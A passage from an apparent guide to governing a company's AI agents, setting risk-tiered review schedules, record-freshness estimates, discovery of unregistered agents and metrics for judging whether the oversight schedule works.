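The schedule below is a suggestion for a company like the one in the example and does not come from any standard. An agent's risk level depends on its effective permissions, so the reporting agent described earlier would count as high risk because the notices agent can email what the reporting agent writes.

| | High risk | Medium risk | Low risk |
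|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent can do | Move money, change important records or send data outside | Read confidential data or write to a shared store | Read only its owner's data |
| Software compares tools and permissions with the record | Hourly | Daily | Weekly |
| Someone decides on a triggered change | Before it takes effect | Before it takes effect if it adds access, otherwise within a week | Within a month |
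| The owner confirms facts that software cannot check | Monthly | Quarterly | Yearly |
| The team does a full review | Quarterly | Yearly | Yearly, for the shared template only |

The freshness formula gives a rough test of the high-risk column. Suppose software can check 18 of the invoice agent's 20 records, and each of those 18 changes monthly. With hourly comparisons, all 18 are correct about 99% of the time. A person has to check the other two, such as whether the approver still compares each draft with the invoice, and these each change about once a year. With monthly confirmation, both are correct about 92% of the time, so all 20 records are correct about 91% of the time. If the owner confirmed the two facts only quarterly, the total would fall to about 78%. In this example, most of the remaining error comes from the two facts that only a person can check, even though they rarely change.

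The work is manageable for a small team. Suppose the company has 6 high-risk, 14 medium-risk and 20 low-risk agents. Suppose also that an owner's confirmation takes 15 minutes, and that a full review takes four hours for a high-risk agent, two for a medium-risk agent and four for the template. The total is then about 165 hours a year, or just over three hours a week. This excludes decisions on triggered changes, which could easily take longer than everything else in a busy company.

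Discovery needs a separate schedule, because an unregistered agent has no risk level yet. The company can set scan frequency by what an agent could reach. On finance and purchasing laptops, which have access to payments and bank details, it could log every new process and look for agents continuously. Hourly scans may be enough elsewhere. The company could also scan code at every commit. Once a day, it could check OAuth grants and the consoles of low-code platforms, then reconcile all the results with the registry.

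### Measuring whether the schedule works

CISA plans to judge agencies' scanning by its cadence, rigour and completeness. Cadence alone can mislead, since a company that scans half its laptops every hour learns nothing about the other half. The company should therefore report both how often each method runs and what share of laptops, accounts and platforms it covers.

The age of a record is the time since someone or something last checked it against evidence. An average can hide the worst cases, so it is better to report the age of the oldest tenth of records at each risk level. An owner can also easily cheat the measure by selecting 50 agents and clicking "confirm all", which makes all 50 records look new. The company can prevent this by counting only checks that come with evidence, such as a fresh list of permissions from the payment system.

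The time from an agent's first action to its registration shows how long it operated before anyone recorded it. If the clerk's agent first edited the supplier register on 3 March and entered the registry on 14 October, the delay was 225 days. The company needs old logs to work this out. If it deletes logs after 90 days, it can often say only that the delay was at least that long. Better discovery can make this measure look worse at first, because it finds agents that have been running unnoticed for years. Managers should expect this, or they may punish the team for finding those agents. They could also report separately on agents that started in the last quarter.

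Neither measure includes agents that nobody has found. To estimate how many the company misses, staff can plant harmless unregistered agents of different kinds and see which ones discovery finds and how quickly. If it finds 15 of 20, the true detection rate for agents like these is probably between about 50% and 90%. The planted agents should include difficult cases, such as a script that runs for ten minutes or an agent in a container, because a test with 20 copies of Claude Code would be weak evidence of how well discovery finds home-made agents. The people who run discovery should not know when the test takes place.

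The company also needs to know how often its records really change. Counting the records that differ at each check gives too low a figure, since two changes between checks look like one. If a share s of the records has changed since the last check, a better estimate is:

> m = −ln(1 − s) / T

For example, if 40 of 100 records have changed in a month, the rate is about 0.51 changes per record per month, not 0.40.

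Full reviews help check what the triggers miss. If the triggers caught 45 changes in a quarter and the full review finds another five, the triggers missed at least 10%, since the review probably missed some too. The kind of change missed matters as much as the number. If four of the five were AI features that suppliers had switched on, assigning someone to read those suppliers' release notes would probably help more than holding the full review twice as often.
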